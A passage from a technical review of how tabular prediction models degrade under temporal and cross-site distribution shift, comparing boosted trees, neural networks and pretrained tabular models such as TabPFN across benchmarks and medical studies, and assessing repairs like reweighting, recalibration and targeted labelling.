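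DISDE could in principle be applied to these databases because they include outcomes for both source and target. The markers for missing tests would make this difficult, as the disability column does in TableShift's public insurance task. If 42% of patients in one hospital have no recorded respiratory rate and almost everyone in the other has one, the marker alone is enough to tell which hospital many of the patients came from.

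## Models trained on past years and used in later ones

A model can lose accuracy even in the place where it was trained, because patients, prices and record-keeping change from year to year. Researchers measure this loss by training on earlier rows and testing on later ones. The results depend very much on how recent the training rows are. On some medical tasks, boosted trees lose their advantage over logistic regression as more time passes after training.

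### Building a test from dates

A time-based test has a training window, a later test period and, where outcomes take time to appear, a gap between the two. A hospital that wants to predict five-year survival for patients diagnosed in 2008 knows the outcomes only of patients diagnosed by 2003. Without the gap, the model would train on outcomes that were not yet known in 2008.

A single cut-off date may fall in an unusual year, so some researchers repeat the test with several cut-offs, which is known as rolling evaluation. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, did this with US records on cancer, COVID-19, intensive care and liver transplants. At each cut-off they trained a model on data up to that point and tested it on every later period, which showed how the model's performance changed over time. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena,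 a benchmark of 142 datasets. Its curators choose a test period at the end of the data that suits the application, then move it back in time to create more tests, as long as at least half of the original rows remain for training.

### Why a random split flatters a model

A random split puts rows from the same week in both the training and test sets. If something unrecorded affects the whole week, the model can learn its effect from the training rows and apply it to the test rows.

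Suppose a shop makes 30% of its deliveries late in half of all weeks and 70% late in the other half, in no predictable order, and a column such as the fuel price identifies the week. After a random split, the training data includes other deliveries from every test week, so the model can predict each week's more common outcome and be right 70% of the time. For a future week, it has no data showing which outcome is more common, so its accuracy averages 50%.

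*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) points out a problem with how researchers use a popular bike-sharing dataset. The task is to predict demand from the date and weather, but researchers usually split the rows at random, so a model can use demand from almost the same moment as the one it is predicting. Of 100 datasets in earlier benchmarks, Rubachev and colleagues thought that 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the dates needed for a time-based split. By their count, eight of these 15 are in TableShift.

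A random split can still be the right choice. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two analysts with the same card transactions. One is looking for fraud in past transactions, and a random split suits her because the rows she wants to classify come from the same period as her training rows. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens, so the test data should come from a later period than the training data.

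### Trees and neural networks on industrial data

TabReD has eight datasets with dates. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover home insurance sales, shop offers, loan defaults and Moscow house prices. The other four come from a large technology company and cover restaurant cooking times, grocery deliveries, car journeys and temperature.

To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues compared XGBoost with three neural networks on three time-based and three random splits of the same size. XGBoost's lead over the MLPs shrank on six of the eight datasets when the test rows came later than the training rows. Trees may be less robust to change over time, or the random splits may have exaggerated their lead by leaking information that trees were better at exploiting.

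Boosted trees still did well on the time-based tests. XGBoost had an average rank of 2.9, compared with 5.0 for a plain MLP and 3.8 for MLP-PLR, a version that first expands each number into a set of periodic functions. Averaging several MLP-PLR networks gave the best rank, 2.4. This fits the suggestion that some of the trees' advantage comes from combining many models.

Two methods designed for distribution shift did not improve on the plain MLP. One was CORAL, which treated nine consecutive periods as its domains. The other refitted the network's last layer on the most recent fifth of the training rows.

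TabReD trains models on the oldest rows, chooses settings on the next oldest and tests on the latest. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* reports that, with the test period fixed, training on the newest rows before it and validating on older ones improved the scores of 11 methods by 2.18% on average. Dividing the rows before the test period at random improved scores by 2.17%, but the results varied much more between runs. This random division doesn't inflate the scores, because the test rows still come later. In separate experiments on three networks, removing the gap between the training rows and the test period improved scores by 1.62%. Using a validation set whose distance from the training rows was closer to that of the test set added 0.59%.

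The choice of training rows can also change which method wins. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, used the revised procedure, so their AUCs can be set beside those of Rubachev and colleagues:

| Method | Shop offers, original | Shop offers, revised | Loan defaults, original | Loan defaults, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.576 | 0.620 | 0.867 | 0.864 |
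| CatBoost | 0.560 | 0.624 | 0.862 | 0.862 |
| MLP | 0.602 | 0.622 | 0.855 | 0.551 |

On shop offers, the MLP's lead over the trees disappears. The trees mostly seem to have needed newer data, although the original results alone could suggest that they cope badly with this shift. The MLP's collapse on loan defaults probably comes from a fault in training or data preparation, since a linear model scores 0.823 in the same comparison.

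Training on data right up to the test period makes sense for deliveries, because the company knows within hours how long each one took. A lender doesn't yet know which of last month's loans will default, so it could not get all of this gain.

### Intensive care over twelve years

In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on data from intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV, divided into four three-year groups from 2008–2010 to 2017–2019. For models trained on the first group, performance fell most in predicting sepsis, where the AUC dropped by 0.090 in the last group.

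They translated this loss into errors for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, with the model alerting at a predicted risk of 10%. The old model would miss five cases and raise 32 false alarms in 2017–2019, compared with four missed cases and 25 false alarms in its own period. A strict label shift can't explain the loss. Sepsis did become rarer, falling from 12.7% of patients to 10.6%, but a strict label shift would leave sensitivity and specificity unchanged, and both fell by eight percentage points.

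Guo and colleagues then trained five robustness methods, including IRM, Group DRO and CORAL, on data from 2008–2016. None was consistently better than ordinary training on the same years. Giving some of them unlabelled data from up to 1,500 patients from 2017–2019 made no meaningful difference. Tuning had mostly selected weak penalties, but stronger ones didn't help either.

### How quickly the trees' lead disappears

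Zhou and colleagues compared boosted trees with logistic regression on seven tabular tasks. The table shows the models' AUCs on a random split over all years and how they performed on years later than their training data.

| Task | Logistic regression, random split | Boosted trees, random split | Result as the models age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer survival | 0.888 | 0.891 | Trees stay ahead |
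| Colon cancer survival | 0.863 | 0.868 | Regression leads after about 4 years |
| Lung cancer survival | 0.894 | 0.894 | Regression leads after about 4 years |
| COVID-19 deaths, US | 0.837 | 0.851 | Regression leads after about 7 months |
| COVID-19 deaths, southwestern Pennsylvania | 0.928 | 0.930 | About equal |
| Death in intensive care | 0.935 | 0.931 | Regression leads throughout |
| Death after joining the liver transplant waiting list | 0.846 | 0.854 | Trees stay ahead |

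The random split also gave higher AUCs, in most cases, than any model that a hospital could have had at the time.

The cancer results may be worse for boosted trees than they look. The outcome is five-year survival, but Zhou and colleagues describe training on all patients diagnosed up to the cut-off, with no gap before the test data. Because survival takes five years to observe, the newest usable diagnoses would in practice be five years old when the model went into use. Five years after the cut-off, logistic regression had caught up with or overtaken the trees on colon and lung cancer. Bohlen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they moved models between Boston and Dresden, where XGBoost's performance fell more than that of simpler models. Boosted trees are therefore a less obvious default for a medical model that won't be updated.

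### Gradual drift

Cai and Ye use salaries to explain gradual drift. Rising pay increases the values in the salary column, which is a covariate shift. There is also a conditional shift if the outcome depends on how much someone earns relative to other people. Suppose a bank's offer appeals mainly to the top fifth of earners, and the cut-off for that group rises from $80,000 to $100,000. Someone earning $90,000 is now less likely to accept, although nothing in their file has changed. Replacing salary with each person's rank among that year's earners would remove this conditional shift.

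Their method learns adjustments of this kind. It replaces each feature x with

x̃ = γ(t) × YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

where t is the date. Here β moves the whole distribution up or down, γ stretches it, and YJ, the Yeo–Johnson transformation, makes it more or less skewed. A small network learns how to set the three values from the date.

On TabReD, the adjustment improved the average rank of TabM, an efficient ensemble of MLPs, from 7.25 to 3.5, ahead of CatBoost at 4.4. Cai and Ye believe this is the first time a neural network has consistently beaten boosted trees under temporal shift, but "consistently" is too strong because at least one boosted-tree library still did better on loan defaults, house prices and weather. The trees also had no comparable adjustment for the date.

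Rubachev and colleagues found that a model's errors on TabReD's loan default data could fall even as the data moved further from the training period, because defaults had become easier to predict. A model trained on newer loans would have made even fewer errors.

### Abrupt breaks

In 1983, US cancer registries introduced codes for how far a tumour had spread. They replaced these with a new set by 1988 and removed that set in 2003. Zhou and colleagues found that the AUC of newly trained lung cancer models jumped in 1983 and again in 1988. Many of the models that relied on the 1988 codes deteriorated sharply in 2003.

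Several important columns went blank in 2003, although the patients themselves did not suddenly change. In the recorded data this is a covariate shift with very little overlap, because few patients in the 1988–2002 training data lack the codes. It may also be partly a conditional shift, because if a blank had previously marked an unusual patient, it stopped doing so once every patient had one.

A policy change, such as looser rules for food stamps, more often causes a conditional shift. A financial crisis would probably cause both kinds of shift, because more loan applicants would have lost their jobs and applicants with identical files would be more likely to default. TabReD doesn't isolate a crisis, so this is a conjecture.

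The type of shift can also depend on whether the table has a column for what changed. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024), which presents a model pretrained on simulated drifting tables, cites a study in which models predicting death in intensive care failed to adapt to COVID-19 patients. The arrival of these patients is a conditional shift if the table has no column for the infection and a covariate shift if it does. Even with the column, the old data contain no COVID-19 patients to learn from.

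Some apparent effects of time may have other causes. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* cites a widely used sepsis model from the health software company Epic, developed on data from 2013–2015. The model performed worse than expected at Michigan Medicine in 2018–2019 and raised many false alarms. Michigan Medicine may also have differed from the hospitals in the training data, so the case doesn't show how much of the problem was due to the model's age.

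### Retraining on recent years or on all years

Old rows make a model's estimates less noisy, but they also pull those estimates towards the past. Suppose a modeller estimates next year's outcome rate for one group by averaging the last W years. With n rows per year, a current rate of p and a drift of d per year, the typical error is about

√[ (d(W + 1)/2)² + p(1 − p)/(nW) ]

The first term comes from the drift, because the average row is (W + 1)/2 years older than the year to be predicted. The other term comes from chance. With p at 30%, the errors in percentage points are:

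| Rows per year | Drift per year | Error, last 4 years | Error, last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 points | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 point | 3.4 | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 0.3 | 1.1 |

A short window is better when the drift is fast or when there are plenty of rows.

The results of Zhou and colleagues broadly follow this pattern. They trained logistic regression on the last four periods, on all past data, and on a random sample of all past data the same size as the four-period set. For COVID-19 deaths across the US, where there were 941,140 patients and the epidemic was changing fast, the last four months always gave the best model. For the 35,293 patients in Pennsylvania, all past data did better than the last four months. The random sample did not, so the benefit came from having more rows. The same was true of intensive care and liver patients, except that the last four periods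 did as well as all past data or slightly better while the model was new.

For breast and lung cancer, however, models trained on only the last four years of data were clearly worse 8 to 22 years after training than models trained on all past years, even when those models used equally small samples. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the older rows to predict without the codes that later disappeared. Old data can therefore help protect against a break that returns the records to an earlier state, but not against a new disease or policy.

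Seasonal patterns are another reason to avoid a very short window. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* finds weekly and yearly cycles as well as trends in TabReD's data. A weather model retrained each December on the previous three months would have no recent example of winter.

The intensive care results show that newer rows can help, but not how many older ones to keep. Guo and colleagues found that training on 2008–2016 instead of 2008–2010 raised the AUC in 2017–2019 by up to 0.049, but the longer period added both more rows and newer ones. Models trained on 2017–2019 alone did better still, by up to 0.071, despite having fewer patients, though no hospital could have had them at the start of 2017. The newest data did not always help in predicting death or ventilation.

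### Whether changes over time are mainly covariate

WhyShift's four large performance drops between years, including the one in New York from 2010 to 2017, were all mainly due to covariate shift. But all four involve public insurance in New York or California and come from just two source datasets, so they are weak evidence about time shifts in general.

The result is also a little surprising, because both states expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, in 2014. The expansion should have made coverage more common among people with the same census answers, which is a conditional shift. DISDE might still attribute little of the loss to that shift, because gains in accuracy for some people can cancel losses for others.

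TabReD and the two medical studies can't resolve the question because they don't divide their losses into covariate and conditional parts. The cancer codes are an example of a large covariate shift, while the salary example suggests that gradual drift can easily be conditional. WhyShift doesn't include income prediction across the same years, which would be a useful further test because the income threshold stays fixed while pay rises.

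## Pretrained tabular models under the same shifts

Boosted trees learn each new table from scratch. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on a very large number of other tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as input and predicts from them, usually without further training. These models often match or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables when the source and target distributions are the same. Their usual pretraining doesn't prepare them for a target that differs from the source, and how they compare with trees after a shift depends on the type of split and the size of the table.

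### Predicting from rows in context

TabPFN and TabICL, two prominent families of these models, learn from synthetic tables. For each table, a program generates a random causal process and samples rows from it. The network receives some rows with their outcomes (the context) and learns to predict the outcomes of the others (the queries). After millions of tables, the developers freeze its weights. A user then supplies source rows as the context and target rows as the queries, and the network returns a probability for each query.

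The network learns to approximate

p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here D is the context and θ is a process that could have generated it. The prediction is an average over all such processes, with more weight on those that are more plausible given the labelled rows.

In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen and colleagues explain why this leaves the models exposed to shift. In pretraining, the context and the queries always come from the same process, so the formula uses one θ for both. A conditional shift breaks that assumption. The assumption still holds under a pure covariate shift, but the network was only trained on queries that resemble the context, so its approximation may be poor for people unlike those in the context.

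To make its final prediction, TabPFN-3 gives every context row a share of its attention, and the probability of an outcome is the total share on rows with that outcome. In the two-group example, the source outcome rate is 0.2 in group A and 0.6 in group B. A query from A that attends equally to all the A rows, and only to them, gets a probability of 0.2. If A's rate in the target has risen to 0.4, the prediction is still 0.2, because the context contains no information about the change.

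Attention can also go to the wrong rows when a group is rare in the context. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated a population in which two groups made up 90% of the context and two others made up 10%. The typical query from a large group put 97% of its attention on its own group, compared with 23% for the typical query from a small group. If a query from B divided its attention like this, with the rest on A, its predicted probability of 1 would be 0.23 × 0.6 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.29. The model would predict 0 for B, although the best rule predicts 1.

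### Nine models on three TableShift tasks

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza and colleagues tested four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, and three other models called Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. They used TableShift's voting, home equity loan (HELOC) and blood lead tasks. The AUC fell by between 0.003 and 0.060 from source to target, with the largest losses on blood lead and the smallest on voting. (Their breakdown by type of pretraining also mentions a few slight improvements, which doesn't fit that range.)

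Models with a higher source AUC generally had a higher target AUC, as with older kinds of model. The HELOC task was a partial exception, where all the source AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.74 and the two versions of TabICL did best on the target data despite middling source scores.

Two of the source test sets have too few rows or too few positive cases to measure these gaps precisely. With 278 source test rows, HELOC's AUC of about 0.72 has a standard error of roughly 0.03. For blood lead, only about 43 of the 1,476 children in the source test set have the outcome, so the standard error is probably between 0.03 and 0.04. Even a gap of 0.060 would then be less than two standard errors from zero. All the models are tested on the same rows, so nine drops in the same direction are not independent evidence.

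Loza and colleagues ran every model with its default settings and included no boosted trees, so their results don't show whether pretrained models lose more or less than trees. They have no voting results for TabFM and LimiX, which needed too much memory. Mitra accepts at most 10,000 training rows, fewer than the voting and blood lead tasks provide, so its large loss on blood lead may be partly due to training on less data.

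Their comparison of pretraining data is unreliable. They found an average gap of about 0.019 for models pretrained on real tables and 0.012 for those pretrained on synthetic ones. But they put TabPFN and TabFM in the "real" group, even though they describe TabFM as trained on synthetic tables. Kim and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both describe TabPFN's pretraining data as synthetic. The two averages therefore compare families of models and are little evidence of the effect of real data.

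### Home equity loans in accuracy and in AUC

On TableShift's HELOC task, boosted trees lost 22.58 points of accuracy, the second-largest loss in the suite, while the pretrained models lost at most 0.060 in AUC. Accuracy and AUC measure different things, so these figures don't establish that pretraining solved most of the problem.

A strict label shift can lower accuracy without changing the AUC. Suppose HELOC had such a shift, and a model correctly identified 93% of people with the source's more common outcome and 21% of people with the other one:

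| Measure | Source | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the source's more common outcome | 74.5% | 43.1% | −31.4 points |
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 52.0% | −22.6 points |
| AUC | Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 |

The change in the base rate could therefore produce the whole accuracy gap even if the model still ranked borrowers equally well. The real HELOC shift isn't a strict label shift, so this shows only what is possible.

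The pretrained models' small loss in AUC shows that a model can keep most of its ranking ability on this task, though that ability was modest to begin with. Pretrained models may still be no more robust than boosted trees, since the trees may also have lost little AUC and the pretrained models may have lost as much accuracy as the trees. Comparing their robustness would require scoring both kinds of model on the same rows with the same measure.

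### Pretraining on tables that drift

If ordinary pretraining fails to prepare a model for shift, developers can put shifts into the synthetic tables, as Helli and colleagues did for Drift-Resilient TabPFN. Each variable in these tables is a weighted sum of its causes, passed through a simple function, with some noise. A second random causal model takes the date as input and outputs changes to some of these weights, so several relationships can drift together. The result can be a covariate shift, a conditional shift or both, depending on where the features and outcome sit in the causal graph.

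The context contains rows from earlier dates, and the queries come from later ones. The model also receives the dates, so it can learn to continue a trend. If a group's outcome rate was 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 in three successive years, a model that does not use the dates would predict about 0.25 for the next year, while one that has learned to extrapolate could predict 0.35.

Helli and colleagues trained the model on about 30 million synthetic tables and tested it on later periods in 18 datasets. On the eight synthetic datasets, its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the best competitor. On the ten real datasets, its AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.820 for ordinary TabPFN, a difference well within the uncertainty. Its accuracy on the real datasets was 0.736, compared with 0.712 for the best competitor. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 0.062 compared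 with 0.083.

The real datasets are the better guide, since the synthetic ones are simple problems with strong drift, closer to the model's pretraining data. On the real datasets, the best AUC for tuned boosted trees was 0.796, so ordinary TabPFN already had almost all of Drift-Resilient TabPFN's AUC lead over the trees. These datasets are also small, partly because TabPFN could not handle large tables and Helli and colleagues had to subsample some of them.

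### Sites, admissions, a crisis and a pair of states

Nguyen and colleagues compared Drift-Resilient TabPFN with a standard version of TabPFN on 14 datasets, one of them in two forms. The drift-resilient model's target accuracy was 1.4 points lower on average. The whole deficit came from seven datasets of images or text that another network had converted into columns of numbers. On the seven ordinary tables, the drift-resilient model was about 0.3 points better on average, because of a gain on the forest cover dataset.

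| Split | TabPFN, source (%) | TabPFN, target (%) | Drift-Resilient TabPFN, target (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, Cleveland to Hungary | 82.4 | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Readmission, emergency to elective | 88.6 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Bank marketing, before to after the September 2008 crash | 90.2 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Income, one US state to another | 79.9 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| Credit default, university to graduate-school education | 84.7 | 81.9 | 81.5 |
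| Income, men to women | 82.0 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Forest cover, 2,000–2,500 m to above 3,000 m | 90.4 | 6.9 | 10.6 |

Only the bank marketing data is split by time. A model that learns to continue trends has no trend to continue when the source is one hospital and the target is another. The test is good evidence that pretraining on drift doesn't give general robustness, but weak evidence against Helli and colleagues' results on dated tables.

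On readmission, the two models have the same accuracy to a tenth of a point in both source and target, probably because both predict "no" for nearly everyone. Accuracy probably rises because elective patients return less often. Women's incomes are likewise easier to predict because few women in the 1994 data earned a high income.

Forest cover is the opposite extreme. Above 3,000 metres, TabPFN is right half as often as random guessing, which would be right 14% of the time with seven forest types. No context row comes from near that height. Nguyen and colleagues show that a simplified one-layer network gives the same prediction for every query completely unlike the context. This may partly explain TabPFN's result, although TabPFN has many layers.

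They call a drop harmful only if it exceeds 4.8 points, a cautious limit on what chance could produce with 1,280 test rows. The 4.3-point drop in bank marketing therefore counts as benign, even though it might well matter to a bank and, if the rows are independent, is more than three standard errors from zero.

Their failure monitor briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on unlabelled new rows while staying correct on labelled source rows. It raises an alarm if this is easier than it was with batches of source rows. The monitor detected most of the harmful shifts but also raised an alarm on almost every batch from the bank marketing and readmission splits.

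### Direct comparisons with boosted trees

*Beyond IID* has the broadest comparison of pretrained models with tuned boosted trees. The researchers tried 25 random configurations of each conventional model, including the trees, and combined the results into ensembles, but used the pretrained models as supplied. On tables with up to 100,000 training rows, the pretrained models were competitive on time-based splits. They fell behind on larger tables and on grouped splits, which keep all the rows from a hospital, country or customer on the same side of the split.

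Many of the time-based datasets are large, so an effect of size could be mistaken for an effect of time. When the researchers related the rank of the best pretrained model to several dataset properties together, only having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split had significant effects. This suggests that moving to an unseen group itself hurts these models, while their poor overall results on time-based splits come mostly from table size.

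The grouped result doesn't transfer directly to hospitals, because some of these tasks require one prediction per customer from many transactions. The benchmark's treatment of group columns also put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage, since the model did substantially better without that treatment. But several of the researchers develop TabPFN or TabICL, so they had no obvious reason to favour tree-based models.

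Kim and colleagues trained income models on data from Arizona, Massachusetts or Michigan and tested them in the same state or another one. They divided people into four groups by high or low income and a binary trait, then averaged the four groups' accuracies so that high and low earners count equally.

| Training and test state | XGBoost | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same state, average of three | 79.13 | 78.86 | 79.64 | 79.62 |
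| Arizona to Massachusetts | 77.96 | 77.66 | 77.95 | 78.03 |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 79.67 | 79.60 | 79.69 | 79.73 |
| Michigan to Arizona | 76.82 | 76.68 | 76.81 | 76.98 |
| Average of the three transfers | 78.15 | 77.98 | 78.15 | 78.25 |

TabPFN-3 leads XGBoost by half a point within states but has no lead when transferred between states, where TabICL still leads XGBoost by 0.1 points. Differences this small, over three transfers, don't show that either kind of model is better.

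### A robust objective for a pretrained model

The robust objectives in TableShift and WhyShift helped networks trained from scratch only a little, but they might help a pretrained one more. Kim and colleagues tried this by adjusting only 8,320 of TabPFN-3's parameters (0.016%), which control how queries distribute their attention. One version uses Group DRO with groups formed by clustering the source rows within each outcome class, so it needs no target data or recorded groups.

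On the three state transfers, this version raised accuracy in the worst of the four groups from 64.2% to 68.3%, and average accuracy across the groups from 78.2% to 78.5%. A second version, based on another robust objective, reached 71.9% in the worst group and 79.2% on average. These gains are larger than those of most robustness methods in the earlier benchmarks.

Some of the gain may come from predicting high incomes more often. Unadjusted TabPFN-3 has a worst-group accuracy in Michigan of 63.5% with a context from Michigan and 71.9% with one from Massachusetts, presumably because high incomes are more common in Massachusetts. Group DRO also reaches 71.9% in Michigan with a Michigan context. Lowering the probability threshold for predicting a high income might produce a similar gain. The adjustment also might not improve ordinary accuracy, the measure that TableShift and WhyShift use.

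## What target data and added features can repair

Most of the methods compared so far learn only from source data. A developer who has some target rows, or who can add a column to the table, has more options. These options need different information, and which one works depends on the kind of shift.

### Matching the repair to the shift

| Shift | Repair | Needed from the target | What must be the same in source and target |
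|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Reweight source rows and retrain | Features | Outcome rates among people with the same features |
| Strict label shift | Recalibrate predicted odds | Base rate, or features to estimate it from | Features of people with the same outcome |
| Conditional, from a missing variable | Add the variable and retrain | The new column, which the source also needs | Outcome rates among people with the same features and the same value of the new variable |
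| Conditional, any cause | Train on target rows | Features and outcomes | Nothing, given enough rows |

Reweighting gives each source row a weight of q(x)/p(x), so it can't help with kinds of people who don't appear in the source. It also reduces precision. When groups A and B swap shares in the two-group example, the weights are 1/3 and 3, and 10,000 weighted source rows are about as informative as 4,300 unweighted ones.

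Recalibration multiplies everyone's predicted odds by the same factor, the target odds of the outcome divided by the source odds. If the base rate rises from 30% to 50%, the factor is 7/3, which changes predictions of 0.2 and 0.6 to 0.37 and 0.78. The new predictions are exactly right under a strict label shift and nearly right in the raised-rates target, where the true rates are 0.40 and 0.80. But when the groups swap shares, the original predictions are already right, and the correction makes both wrong. Knowing the new base rate is therefore not enough to justify recalibrating.

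A developer without target outcomes can estimate the base rate from how often the model predicts "yes", as Lipton and colleagues do:

share predicted "yes" = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

In the example, the source model has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.86. Under the strict label shift, it predicts "yes" for 32% of people, which gives the correct base rate of 50%. In the raised-rates target, it still predicts "yes" for 25%, so the estimate stays at 30% and the developer sees no change. After the swap, it predicts "yes" for 75%, which would require a base rate of 170%. Because that is impossible, the developer can at least tell that the assumption has failed.

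Conditional shift needs more investigation because it can have several causes. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) lists a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder and selection bias, which look the same in the data but need different solutions. For example, a change in a benefit's eligibility rules requires outcomes recorded under the new rules, while a shift in a hidden confounder may require adding a column that measures it.

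### WhyShift's region search

Liu and colleagues developed a search for the kinds of people whose outcomes differ most between source and target. It needs labelled rows from both and has four steps:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish source rows from target rows, and use it to weight both sets to the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Fit one model, f_P, to the weighted source rows and another, f_Q, to the weighted target rows.
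3. Compute the disagreement |f_P(x) − f_Q(x)| for every row in both sets.
4. Fit a shallow decision tree that predicts the disagreement from the features. Any leaf where the predicted disagreement exceeds a chosen threshold is a risk region.

The search needs two models because nobody observes the same person's outcome in both places. At each step, the tree uses the split that best separates rows where the two models disagree a lot from rows where they disagree little. If the outcome rate stayed at 0.2 in group A but rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in group B, the disagreements would be 0 and 0.3, and the tree would flag B.

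A large disagreement can also be noise. If f_Q is off by 0.1 for a group with few target rows, the search records a disagreement of 0.1 even if nothing has changed. A real disagreement also doesn't always make labels useful. In the raised-rates target, the models disagree by 0.2 for everyone, but the best yes-or-no decisions are the same as before.

Liu and colleagues applied the search to income prediction, with 20,000 training rows from California and 4,000 rows from the target. With Puerto Rico as the target, they describe the region it found as college-educated people in business and educational jobs, but the rule in their figure is narrower. It selects only women aged 31 or over with at least a college education who work about 35 to 49 hours a week in management, business, finance, law, education or entertainment. When both models were neural networks, the search again selected college-educated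 women, now aged 39 or over, but did not use occupation.

### 250 labels from the region

Liu and colleagues then added 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows to the Californian training data, drawn either from the region or at random from all of Puerto Rico. They tested logistic regression, a neural network, random forest, LightGBM and XGBoost. The rows from the region raised target accuracy more than the random ones, and the pattern was similar with 100, 200 and 300 rows. The paper shows these results in a bar chart without printed values, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

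The advantage makes sense if the region is small. If it covered 5% of workers, a random sample of 250 would include only about 12 people from it. Selecting people by their features also doesn't bias the outcome rates among people with the same features, whereas selecting them by outcome would.

However, the targeted sample required more than 250 labels, because the search had already used labelled Puerto Rican rows to find the region. A developer with up to 4,000 such rows could train on them directly. The search was also unstable with little target data. XGBoost and LightGBM overfitted the target rows, so Liu and colleagues used random forest in this experiment.

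As an alternative that doesn't need f_Q, they suggest looking for target rows where the source model's prediction is far from the actual outcome. But this wouldn't distinguish a change between source and target from outcomes that are hard to predict in both. If a group's outcome rate is 50% in both places, the model's average error for that group is 0.5 even when it predicts the rate exactly.

### The English-proficiency column

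The jobs in the region tend to require communication, and Puerto Rico is mainly Spanish-speaking, so Liu and colleagues added a column for English proficiency from the census records. In the first version of their paper, XGBoost's accuracy without the column is 81.7% in California and 71.4% in Puerto Rico, a drop of 10.3 points. With the column, its accuracy is 81.8% and 79.7%, a drop of 2.1 points. (The published version reports the same drops, but its accuracies are slightly different and don't quite match them.) Most of the reduction was in the conditional part of the drop, and target accuracy improved for all 22 methods.

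Adding the same column did not significantly improve performance in South Dakota, although most of the loss there also came from conditional shift. Adding a missing variable may therefore help in one target but not in another.

Even in Puerto Rico, where the remaining drop is small, the repair is less complete than it looks. Answering "no" for every worker would still be almost ten points more accurate than using the repaired model, so the model's relative regret is at least 92%.

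The column may also have helped for a reason other than the one Liu and colleagues propose. If Californians who speak little English tend to earn less, the model will predict low incomes for many Puerto Ricans, which is usually correct. Accuracy would then rise even if English made no difference to pay in Puerto Rico, because the column would partly indicate who lives there.

Liu and colleagues call the case study a heuristic illustration, not a rigorous analysis, and say that the idea for the column came from prior knowledge about language. A proper test would cover many pairs of states. It would fix the candidate columns in advance, choose among them with one set of target labels and measure accuracy on another. It would also include a column that differs between the two places but is unrelated to pay, to see how much of the gain comes from identifying the place. A test of targeted labeling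 should give both sampling methods the same total number of labels, including those used to find the region. Recalibrating to the target's base rate would be a useful baseline for both repairs.

The threshold for a risk region also needs a justification. For their subgroup tests, Singh and colleagues recommend that domain experts choose the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss that matter, because these choices determine what a test can find.

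### Correcting a few columns

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, criticize the region search for fitting two models separately and subtracting one from the other, since the errors of both end up in the difference. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model fixed and learns only a correction from target outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, it minimizes

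average target loss of [h(x) + Σ δ_j x_j] + λ Σ |δ_j|

Here h(x) is the source model's predicted log-odds and δ_j is the correction for column j. The penalty λ sets most corrections to zero, and the columns with nonzero corrections are those whose relation with the outcome may have changed. One version adds a synthetic copy of every column. The copies keep the correlations between columns but have no link of their own to the outcome, so a real column is kept as a candidate only if it matters clearly more than its copy.

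Lyu and colleagues tested this on three health datasets by simulating outcomes and changing how they depended on chosen columns. The version of SGShift with copies identified those columns with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.99, compared with 0.52 to 0.76 for WhyShift's search. The test favours SGShift, because the simulated changes have much the same form as its correction and WhyShift's search is designed to find groups of people rather than columns. Even so, the results show that the columns in a risk region do not reliably show what has changed.

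With the original outcomes, SGShift recovered 90% of the performance lost in the target using less than a third of the columns. It also repaired all 87 state-to-state losses that Lyu and colleagues found in income prediction, in many cases using fewer than 5% of the columns. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15% of the loss in the health data, and reweighting for label shift recovered less than 25% on average.

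Lyu and colleagues conclude that neither covariate nor label shift alone can explain these losses. That conclusion is too strong, because they also say that covariate reweighting probably failed for lack of data, and because a correction fitted to target outcomes can repair mistakes the model was already making in the source on kinds of people who are more common in the target.

### Choosing a model with target labels

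Target labels can also help a developer choose between models trained only on source data. Liu and colleagues tested income prediction models trained on California data in Puerto Rico. They found that choosing configurations by target accuracy substantially improved both tree ensembles and DRO, but did little for the imbalance methods. They conclude that even a small target sample is useful for choosing between models.

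Puerto Rico is an unusually favourable case, since even a configuration that has learned almost nothing can do well there. Small samples are also noisy. With 100 labelled rows, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four points, so the best of 200 configurations may owe its place partly to luck. (Differences between configurations are somewhat more precise, because all of them are tested on the same rows.)

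### Language-model embeddings

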